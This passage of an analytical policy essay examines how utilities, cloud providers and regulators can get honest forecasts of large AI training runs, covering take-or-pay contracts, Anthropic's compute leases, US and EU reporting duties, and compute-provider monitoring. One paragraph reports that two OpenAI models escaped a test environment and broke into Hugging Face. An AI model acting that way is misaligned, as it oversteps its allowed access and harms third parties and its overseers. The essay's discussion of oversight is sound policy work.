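Such a penalty works well against duplicate requests. Suppose a developer requests 300 MW at each of five sites but intends to build at only one. If requests are free, the queue includes all 1,500 MW. Under the Ohio terms, the developer would pay every year for 1,020 MW that it never uses under the other four contracts.

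It works less well against padding. Take a developer that will certainly build but doesn't know how much power the site will need. Any amount from 200 to 400 MW is equally likely, so the average is 300. Let the charge for one megawatt over the life of the contract be 1, and let u be the profit the developer loses on each megawatt it needs and can't get, after paying for the power. If it contracts for x megawatts, one more megawatt adds 0.85 to its bill whenever its need turns out to be below 0.85x, and earns it u whenever its need is above x. At the best request the two balance:

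0.85 × chance that need is below 0.85x = u × chance that need is above x

With needs spread evenly between 200 and 400 MW, this gives

x = (400u + 170) ÷ (u + 0.7225)

| Profit lost per missing megawatt (u) | Best request | 85% of that request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 278 MW | 236 MW |
| 1 | 331 MW | 281 MW |
| 5 | 379 MW | 322 MW |
| 10 | 389 MW | 331 MW |

The developer would ask for at least 400 MW if overstatement cost nothing, but with a minimum bill and a u of 10, it asks for 389 MW. An AI data centre presumably has a high u, because a power shortage leaves expensive chips idle, so the tariff reduces its request only slightly. A developer with a cheap alternative, such as spare room at another site, has a low u and should ask for less than it expects to need.

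All four developers in the table have the same honest forecast. Their requests differ by more than 100 MW because a shortage would cost each of them a different amount, which the utility doesn't know. No single discount is right for both the developer with a u of 10 and the one with a u of 1. AEP's method of counting 85% of the requested capacity would be about 10% too high on average for the first and about 6% too low for the second.

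The Texas payment also penalizes only overstatement, and the penalty is smaller. A developer that requests an extra 100 MW must pay another $5 million. If it eventually gets that money back, it loses only what the money could have earned in the meantime, which is $500,000 a year at a 10% return. That is a small cost for the option to build a much larger site.

A take-or-pay contract would have the same strengths and weaknesses for a compute provider. A lab that feared running short would still book more chips than it expected to use, and a lab could hide a run by leaving it out of its forecast without being charged. Hidden runs would matter more to a regulator than to the provider.

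### Signed contracts and metered use

A signature on a contract with a minimum bill shows that the developer thought the deal worth its risk. It doesn't show that the developer expected to build. Let v be the profit per megawatt if the project goes ahead, again measured against a charge of 1, and let p be the chance that it does. If a failed project has to pay all its minimum charges, signing is worthwhile when

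p × v > (1 − p) × 0.85

With a v of 1, the developer signs if the chance is above 46%. With a v of 5, it signs if the chance is above 15%. That 15% threshold falls to 8% if the developer signs through a subsidiary that can walk away and lose only its collateral, which is half of the minimum charges. A signature is therefore weaker evidence that a data centre will be built when data centres are more profitable.

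The 5,642 MW signed under AEP Ohio's new tariff may therefore include some projects that are unlikely to be built. The contracts still protect the utility's money, because developers have agreed to pay for the lines either way, and other customers may care more about that than about an accurate forecast. But most of AEP Ohio's signed load is exempt from the new terms for now. Developers had signed for 12,219 MW, or 68% of the current total of 17,861 MW, before the tariff took effect.

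Only metered consumption can show whether a site needed the power it requested. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) separates sites that have permission to switch on from those ERCOT has observed running. In March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW and observed 3,883 MW, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that compiles ERCOT's published figures. The observed figure adds up the highest consumption each site has ever reached, even if those peaks came on different days, so the sites don't necessarily use this much regularly or at the same time.

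The gap of more than 5 GW isn't evidence of padding either. Data centres fill up over several years, and if a site draws half of what its owner requested, the owner may have overstated its needs, lost a tenant or be waiting for chips. Metered use shows the size of a forecast's error but not its cause. In Ohio, even measuring the error will take a while, because the utility expects some of its contracted sites to come online only by 2035. A provider that rents out chips for a 60-day training run would know within months whether the lab had used them.

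## How AI labs book computing capacity today

Rival AI labs now rent chips from the same company and, in at least one case, on the same campus. But each lab leases its own block of capacity, usually for years, and decides what to run on it, so no scheduler chooses between the labs' training runs. Cloud companies also sell short reservations with fixed dates, which look more like the 2022 mechanism but are far too small for the biggest runs.

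### Reservations for days or months

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks. The customer enters the type and number of machines, the length of the booking, the earliest start date and the latest end date (AWS, *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*). AWS then offers a block with a set start date and price. If several dates would work, the customer sees the cheapest offer (AWS, *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*). The request is much like a statement of work without the odds or the value of the job.

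Google's nearest equivalent is the calendar mode of its Dynamic Workload Scheduler. The limits below come from AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* and Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*. Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs, and Google's own are TPUs.

| | Amazon Capacity Blocks | Google calendar mode |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 64 machines per block, 256 per organisation on any date | 80 GPU machines or 1,024 TPU chips per request |
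| Duration | 1 to 14 days, or whole weeks up to 182 days | 1 to 90 days |
| Notice | 30 minutes to 8 weeks | At least 87 hours for GPUs and 6 hours for TPUs |
| Payment | In full when booking | From the start date, used or not |
| Cancellation | Never | Free more than 30 days ahead, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least 4 days away |

Sixty-four machines contain 512 GPUs, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks expands to new regions* (2024), so an organisation can book at most 2,048 GPUs at once, or 4% of those in the 50,000-chip example. If those 2,048 were H100s running at 40% utilisation for the full 182 days, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of 10²⁶. Newer chips would perform at least twice as many. The maximum duration has grown from 28 days in 2024 to 182, but AWS (2026) still gave 64 machines as the largest block in June.

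Customers don't seem able to learn much from Amazon's prices about which weeks are busy, whereas under the 2022 price rule each week has its own price. In January 2026 Amazon raised its prices by about 15%, and one hourly rate went from $34.608 to $39.799 in every region. At the new rate, reserving 256 machines for 182 days would cost $44.5 million, paid in advance. InfoQ (2026) quotes the cloud economist Corey Quinn, who called the increase a policy decision rather than a result of supply and demand. Miami Herald reported that prices for some reservations rose by about another 20% in June, which Amazon attributed to periodic updates based on supply and demand.

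Full prepayment makes a phantom booking expensive. Amazon's terms match only the 100% row of the HP Labs contract, so a customer that is unsure of its dates can't make a partial commitment and may wait instead. Suppose a block costs $1 million, the job is worth $3 million, and there is a 70% chance that a similar block will still be available at the same price once the job is ready. If the job will be ready with probability p, booking now gains 3p − 1 on average and waiting gains 1.4p, in millions of dollars. The customer books now only if p is above 62.5%. Amazon can infer this from the booking only if it also knows what the job is worth to the customer.

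Google's cancellation rule is much more lenient on placeholder bookings. Customers can see GPU availability 60 days ahead and TPU availability 120 days ahead. If they book as soon as a date appears, they can hold a GPU booking for about 30 days, or a TPU booking for about 90, and still cancel for free. These bookings give Google an early indication of demand, but some of them may come from customers who are only keeping their options open.

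Customers arrange larger bookings through the cloud provider's staff. Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team* describes how a customer and Google agree on a start date and duration for a block of clustered GPUs, and Google then drafts the request. A lab planning a large run could tell its account manager how likely the run is to start on that date, but nothing in this procedure rewards the lab for an accurate estimate.

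### Leases for years

Frontier labs get most of their rented capacity through much longer contracts. Anthropic's are the best documented because it published an IPO prospectus in October 2026. By the prospectus's November amendment, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much capacity it uses.

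Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum payments to the three large cloud companies:

| Provider | Minimum | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the shortfall, and can cancel only over a serious breach by Amazon |
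| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only over a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

These are take-or-pay contracts, and they weaken the incentives a scheduler's prices are meant to create. As long as Anthropic's spending with Google is below the minimum, another training run there adds nothing to its total bill. Anthropic does give up whatever other work the chips could have done, but Google doesn't know what that work is, and Anthropic does.

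The size of a lease is also a biased forecast of what the lab expects to need. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows the demand, and that it plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Taken literally, a lab that commits to the 10th percentile of its possible needs has a 10% chance of paying for unused chips and a 90% chance of running short. That is the best choice if

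0.1 × cost of an unused chip = 0.9 × cost of a missing chip

so an unused chip would have to hurt nine times as much as a missing one. Under Ohio's minimum bill, a data-centre developer may err in the other direction, so a provider can't treat either kind of commitment as an average forecast.

### What outsiders can learn from a lease

Information about some of this capacity is public years before the chips arrive, because Anthropic's suppliers file their own reports. In a filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre company, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, with delivery spread over 2027 and 2028. Lenders also see details of this capacity. Epoch AI, a research group, describes $34.5 billion of debt behind a five-year lease of more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic.

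*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that SpaceX's computing campus in Memphis has 670,000 AI chips and a load of 1.29 gigawatts, or about 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 401 megawatts would support roughly 208,000 chips.

That figure caps the size of any run at the Kentucky site, but Anthropic could use the chips there to train one very large model, start four 50,000-chip runs at the same time, or answer customers' questions and train nothing. The company's accounts later include a split between research and serving customers. In the first half of 2026, by Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. But the research total covers thousands of experiments as well as the flagship runs, and the accounts don't include start dates.

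A block booking, by contrast, gives the provider the exact dates and number of chips, but only a few weeks ahead and only for a small job. Neither arrangement gives the provider the probability that a particular large run will be ready to start in a particular month.

### Rivals on one campus

SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and competes with it through xAI, the developer of Grok, which SpaceX owns. According to the SpaceX prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted in May 2026, Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 while Anthropic had access to capacity across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic has since signed further deals, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the total at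 up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

Google also rents computing capacity from SpaceX. It pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Asianet Newsable puts the capacity at roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. The Next Web reports that Google called the deal a bridge to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, so the chips are probably for serving customers, not for a planned training run.

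Hardware influences how SpaceX divides its computing capacity more than forecasts do. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the other sites were more than 10 miles away and that Colossus 1 contained several generations of chips. In a single training run, the faster chips would have waited for the slower ones. SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic and kept newer facilities mainly for its own models.

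The 2022 model assumes a pool of identical chips, but distant buildings with different hardware amount to several smaller clusters. Even if all 670,000 chips in Memphis were interchangeable, the campus would be only 13 times as large as a 50,000-chip run. The theorem requires a ratio of about 470, before accounting for its unstated constant.

A lab can also lose leased capacity early. Either side can end the original Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, has said the company might need to take the capacity back if computing power became extremely scarce. A 60-day run already in progress could finish within the notice period, but a 12-week run would have to start no later than six days after the notice. The decision to take capacity back rests with a competitor, whereas a fixed rule decides evictions in the 2022 mechanism.

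Anthropic lists this kind of dependence as a business risk in its prospectus. It warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first, and could "gain insight" into its computing requirements that would inform their competitive strategies, as Forlini reports. This is direct evidence that a lab worries about what its providers know, but not that a provider has misused anything, since companies list many risks in a prospectus that never materialise. A statement of work would also give providers the start dates and odds.

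Anthropic is also becoming less dependent on any one provider. It has built software that distributes work across several clouds and types of chip, and it is leasing equipment for its own data centres, with rent totalling $125.2 billion over five years. Each supplier has less power to make Anthropic forecast honestly as it becomes easier for Anthropic to move a training run to another supplier.

### Futures on the price of a GPU-hour

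A futures market could in principle collect forecasts without asking anyone for them. A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date, so that price reflects traders' expectations. In *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, Dina (2026) reported in August that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Campbell later reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not get regulatory approval in time for its October launch.

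Silicon Data, which produces the price indexes, already publishes estimated prices for up to 36 months ahead, according to 杨's *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. 杨 also points out that nobody can store an hour of computing. Traders can buy oil in January and keep it until March, which ties the two prices together. Because they can't do this with GPU-hours, the later price could rise well above January's if traders expected high demand in March.

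Even in a very active market, traders would learn little about an individual run. The indexes track average hourly rents across many suppliers, so a lab training on chips it has already leased would move them only if it needed extra chips or had spare ones to sublet. A lab planning to rent thousands of chips in March could quietly buy futures beforehand. Other traders might notice the price rising, but they wouldn't know whether a training run, a popular new product or a delayed data centre had caused it.

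### Where a scheduler would still be useful

A shared scheduler may be less useful to frontier labs than the three-lab example might suggest. Its main benefit is filling the gap when a run is late, but a lab with a long lease can fill that gap with its own experiments. To get a small saving, the lab would have to tell a compute provider, and perhaps a rival, when its next big run was due.

The same scheduler makes more sense inside a single lab. Google's price to SpaceX is about $8,400 per chip per month. At that rate, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026, $9.86 billion, would pay for about 390,000 chips, or 470 times as many as an 830-chip job uses. If we again ignore the constant, the scheduler could handle the lab's many small experiments, but managers would still have to set aside chips for a 50,000-chip run themselves.

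Teams within a company have weaker reasons to hide their plans from one another, though they may still exaggerate them to get more chips. SpaceX can now value its own teams' chip use at the price outside customers pay. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk has warned engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs that Anthropic and Google would pay to rent. An internal scheduler could charge teams that price for capacity they book but don't use. But the resulting forecasts would belong to the lab, and a provider or regulator would see them only if the lab shared them.

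A publicly funded cluster would avoid the problem of an owner that competes with its users. Supercomputer users are also already used to stating how long their jobs will take. The cluster would mostly attract researchers and smaller companies, since labs with computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars have little reason to wait for time on it.

Commercial clouds also lack a standard option for customers that are too big for a block booking and too small for a lease lasting years. A company that wants 5,000 chips in about six months, but isn't sure of the exact month, currently has to negotiate. A statement of work would suit it well, and the provider could charge for inaccurate odds. But 5,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% utilisation perform only about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the example run. The provider's best forecasts would therefore be for runs too small for a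 regulator with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to ask about.

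## Legal duties to report planned training runs

A regulator that wants early notice of the largest training runs can order labs to report their plans. The United States proposed such a duty in 2024, and the European Union has one in force. Both require a lab to report a run above a size threshold if the lab plans it or knows that it will happen.

### The US proposal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop the most capable AI models. The department surveyed companies in January 2024. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent duty to report in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

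The draft rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), covered any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have had to notify the bureau on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October of any such activity planned for the next six months.

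The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's plans and security, who held the model's weights, and how the model had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Companies would have had 30 days to answer. After each notice, a company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies passed the thresholds and that the new reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about eight weeks of one employee's time each, a small burden for a lab planning a $400 million run. The law behind the draft also protects the reports from rivals by barring the government from publishing them unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

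The cluster threshold is ambiguous because chips work faster with less precise numbers, and the draft didn't say which precision to use. Without that gain, a cluster of H100s running at peak speed needs about 101,000 chips to reach 10²⁰ operations per second, so the 100,000-chip cluster that the three labs share would fall just short. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov says that lower precision usually doubles the speed of older chips. At double the speed, about 50,500 chips would be enough.

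### Legal basis and fate

The draft rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand reports from companies to make sure industry can supply the armed forces. The bureau argued that the government had to know which AI models military suppliers could rely on. Critics in industry and Congress objected that this stretched a law about defence supplies to cover general oversight of commercial software. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to store it and whether quarterly notices were too frequent.

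President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, and the duty never took effect. The Defense Production Act still lets the President demand information, so a later administration could impose a similar duty without a new law.

### What six months' notice would have revealed

Suppose a lab plans to start the 60-day example run on 1 March 2027. Its notice of 15 July 2026 would cover only the period to 15 January, so the run would first appear in the October notice, giving a useful four and a half months' warning. But if the lab decided on 16 January to start at once, the run would finish in mid-March, a month before the next notice was due. A lab could rarely rent 50,000 chips that quickly, but one with a long lease may already have them.

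A planned run can slip within the six-month window without making the lab's notice wrong. Anthropic's delay from November to January, for example, would have left an October notice accurate, because both dates fall before 15 April. But the notice would have been nearly useless for scheduling, since it need not say in which of the six months the run will start. The bureau could have asked for a date in its follow-up questions, but the draft's list of topics mentions neither dates nor odds.

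A series of notices would have been more informative than any single one, because a run listed in October, January and April that never started would stand out. A chip maker's repeatedly revised soft orders stand out in a similar way.

### The EU's duty to notify

The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Article 52 requires the company that develops the model (the "provider") to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the company learns that it will.

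The second half of that rule creates the duty to report plans. According to the Act's preamble, companies allocate computing resources to a training run in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. In its 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run begins, either from the hardware they will use or from the model's design and data. The Commission says the guidelines are not legally binding but give the interpretation it will follow in enforcing the Act.

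The example run performs about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so it crosses 10²⁵ on its sixth day. A lab would not book 50,000 chips for 60 days if it expected to stop in the first week, so a lab that makes a firm booking on 1 December for a March start arguably already knows the run will cross the threshold. In that case it should notify by 15 December, eleven weeks before the run begins. If the two-week clock started only when the run crossed the threshold, the notice could arrive on day 20, with a third of the training done.

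If the lab thinks the run has a 70% chance of going ahead, it can reasonably say that it doesn't yet know whether the run will happen. The duty then starts only once the lab is sure. The notice must show that the model meets the condition or will meet it, but it doesn't have to include a schedule, so a delay from March to May wouldn't change its contents.

The EU rule is stricter about which operations a lab must add together. The US draft counted the operations in a training run, which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data, but didn't say whether successive stages of training the same model count together. A lab that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 6 × 10²⁵ for later stages could have argued that neither was reportable. The EU Act adds these together, for a total of 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is 14 times its threshold.

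### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, but it could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The Commission also gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists these powers article by article. The power to demand documents matters most for planned runs, because a lab's internal budgets and chip bookings can show what it believed on a certain date, which observing the run later cannot reveal. 高 also describes a new channel for whistleblowers, through which an engineer who knows that a lab approved a large run in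 December could contradict the lab's claim that it decided only in March.

So far the Commission has mainly asked companies for information. The AI Office, its unit for supervising these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 recipients and covered safety, security and copyright. Those duties mostly apply to models that already exist, so a fine for late notification would be a much better test of the duty to report plans.

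The AI Office may also have trouble noticing a missing report. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament as a member, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A plan that exists only in a lab's internal documents is harder to discover than a break-in at another company.

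### California and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the most prominent American law on frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

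California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to report planned training runs. A developer's plans affect only whether the law covers it, because once it has begun training a model, the operations it still intends to use count towards the threshold of 10²⁶. The largest covered developers must publish a safety framework. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

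No federal law requires advance notice either. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. None of these covers when a lab will next train a model. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

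Other proposals cover more of what happens inside a lab. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would have labs tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures could reveal a good deal about the pace of research, but they would not necessarily show whether a large run will start in a given month.

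| | US proposal of 2024 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations in a run | 10²⁵ operations in total | 10²⁶ operations in total |
| Covers plans | Yes, for the next six months | Yes, once the company knows | No |
| Deadline | Every quarter | Two weeks | On release, or after an incident |
| Maximum fine | $10,000, and up to a year in prison | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |
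| Status | Never took effect | In force | In force |

The fines differ widely in what they could deter. In the earlier example, a lab gained $20 million by reporting 57 days instead of 60, and with a 10% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter this was $200 million. The maximum EU fine reaches that amount for a company with a turnover of about $6.7 billion. The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine is too low by a factor of 20,000, although the threat of prison might also deter executives. Mills describes a Senate bill from September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If a false notice counted as a violation, it would have to go uncorrected for 800 days before the maximum penalty reached $200 million.

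### How likely a run has to be before a lab reports it

Under the HP Labs contract, a lab's average bill rises as its reported probability moves further from its honest estimate. Legal duties like the American and European ones don't require labs to report a probability. The lab decides whether a run is certain enough to count as planned or known, and it has its own reasons to set that threshold high or low.

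Suppose a lab expects to lose $50 million in fines if it trains without having given notice. Giving notice early costs it $5 million in lost secrecy, whether or not the run happens. If p is the probability of the run, the lab gains by giving notice when

p × $50 million > $5 million

or when p is above 10%. For a second lab, which would lose $30 million from giving notice, the break-even point is 60%. If both put the chance of a run at 40%, the first gives notice and the second stays silent, even though their forecasts are identical.

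Higher fines would bring in more notices, but each notice would be weaker evidence that the run will happen. At an expected fine of $500 million, the break-even points drop to 1% and 6%, and the regulator would hear about nearly every run the labs had seriously discussed. At $20 million, the first lab would give notice only if a run were at least 25% likely, and the second would never give notice. Only a regulator who knew how much each lab valued secrecy could infer the likelihood of a run from the notices.

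A government could instead ask for the probability and charge for errors. The charge would be F × (x − q)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. By the same calculation as for the reservation contract, a lab with a secrecy stake of s understates its probability by s/(2F). If s is $5 million, F has to be $25 million to hold the understatement to 10 percentage points. An honest lab with a 50% chance of training would then pay $6.25 million whether or not the run happens. The government could pay that amount back as a flat sum to everyone who files, but I doubt many legislatures would vote to fine labs for honest uncertainty.

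### Runs that stop just below the line

A lab whose planned run is just over a reporting threshold may be able to avoid it without lying, by shortening the run. At the price Google pays SpaceX, about $8,400 per chip per month, 50,000 chips cost $14 million a day. A sensible lab trains until one more day would add less value than it costs. If the lab chose 60 days for that reason, the last three days cost $42 million and are worth only slightly more. By stopping on day 57, the lab therefore loses very little and keeps the run below the American threshold. Its report is true, but the regulator gets no warning of a model almost exactly as capable as the one first planned.

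A lab of this size could not realistically trim its run to stay under the European threshold, because it would have to stop on the fifth day. A smaller company could. A run on 5,000 H100s for 60 days takes 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold, so the mid-sized customer who would get the most from a shared scheduler also has a reason to trim its run.

A lab can also plan a short run and extend it. Suppose it plans a 57-day run starting on 1 February 2027. Under the US draft, it would have nothing to report on 15 January. On 29 March it decides that the model is still improving and trains for three more days, which takes the run past 10²⁶. The next notice, on 15 April, would describe a run that ended two weeks earlier. Labs can have good reasons to extend runs, so the regulator could prove bad faith only with documents showing that the lab had planned the extension from the start.

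Setting the reporting threshold well below the level at which more demanding duties begin would make it harder to hide runs trimmed to avoid those duties. Suppose labs had to report the expected size of every run above 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the more demanding duties started at 10²⁶. A lab could still avoid those duties by trimming three days from a run, but it would have to report the run. The regulator would see a cluster of runs at 98% of the upper threshold and could ask about them. However, labs would have more paperwork, and government files would contain more of their plans, which could leak.

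### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026). backslashN quotes the post's further remark that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that the totals include the later stages of training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do, but the US draft, with its threshold of 10²⁶, would not have required notice of the runs that produced them.

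In 2024 the bureau wrote that the threshold exceeded all or virtually all models in use. It expected the department to update the number over time, which might limit how many more companies had to report. Updates would do so only if they raised the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because each year a lab needs fewer operations to reach a given level of ability.

Nesov's guesses give an idea of the speed. He supposes that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then get about three times as much out of each operation, so a lab could now match the model with 10²⁶. Likewise, a weaker model that used to take 10²⁶ operations would now take about 3.3 × 10²⁵, which the 50,000 chips in the example reach in 19 days. To keep covering such models, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵. After another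 threefold gain, it would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵, close to the EU's current threshold.

backslashN considers the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking compute. Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions, and he thinks that the largest Claude models probably did exceed 10²⁶. His estimate for Anthropic's next big run is 15 times the threshold, and no lab could trim that to fit. A duty set at 10²⁶ would therefore still give warning of the very largest runs, while missing many of the models that people actually use.

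Lowering the number, however, brings in more companies and many harmless runs. A law could instead base the duty on what a model can do. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for labs to set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training. Labs can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be, and loss falls when methods improve, even if the number of operations stays the same.

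Loss has two weaknesses as a trigger for advance reports. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Compute providers also can't see it. An outsider can estimate the number of operations from billing records, but only the lab can measure the loss, so only the lab would know whether its forecast was right.

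## Checking reports against recorded use

Scoring a forecast requires a record of what happened. A lab can keep its training loss private, but a cloud provider already records chips and hours for billing. Heim and colleagues want governments to check developers' reports against these records, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose a scheme modelled on banking rules. Two proposals from November 2026 go further. Under them, labs would log everything their chips do, and outside auditors would check the log.

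### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed some of them. They sorted the available information partly by how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Information | Example | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company name, payment details | Yes | Often |
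| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | Partly, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Content of the job | Code and data | No | Doesn't arise |

The provider can also learn about a job from the order, because the customer has to say how it wants its chips connected. An order for tens of thousands of chips on one fast network suggests large-scale training. Once the job is running, steady heavy use, regular traffic between machines and little contact with the internet are further signs of it.

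Software can be trained to recognise jobs from data like this. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, but they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Suppose a provider runs 200 large jobs a year, of which four are reportable training runs, and its classifier classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will probably flag all four runs and about ten other jobs, so about 70% of its flags will be wrong. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, and following up when the classifier's result is uncertain or doesn't match the declaration.

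### Estimating the size of a run

A provider can estimate the number of operations from its bills, but it has to assume a utilisation rate, and whether a run is reportable can depend on that assumption. The example run is just over 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, but only 8.8 × 10²⁵ at the 34% that Heim and colleagues use. If the provider collects data from counters on the chips, it can measure utilisation instead.

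Either method gives an upper limit for any single run, because the customer may have used some of the operations for something else. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training run. If a customer's total is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its largest run may have used anything from 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶.

Heim and colleagues also want providers to track the rate of use. The chips in the example perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in 58 days. A provider that sees this rate in the first week can ask about the customer's plans without waiting for the total to build up.

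### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have to find out who their customers are, who ultimately owns them and whether their transactions make sense. Egan and Heim propose similar duties for companies that rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model. A provider would verify the customer's identity and owners, ask in broad terms what the computing is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets its chips to. It would then watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose, such as a pattern typical of training from a customer that said it was only serving models to users.

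Providers would also set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the reporting threshold. The example run would trigger these on days 29 and 47. But the provider would normally know about the run much earlier, because a customer has to negotiate with sales staff to get 50,000 chips, and such a large order serves as a kind of advance report.

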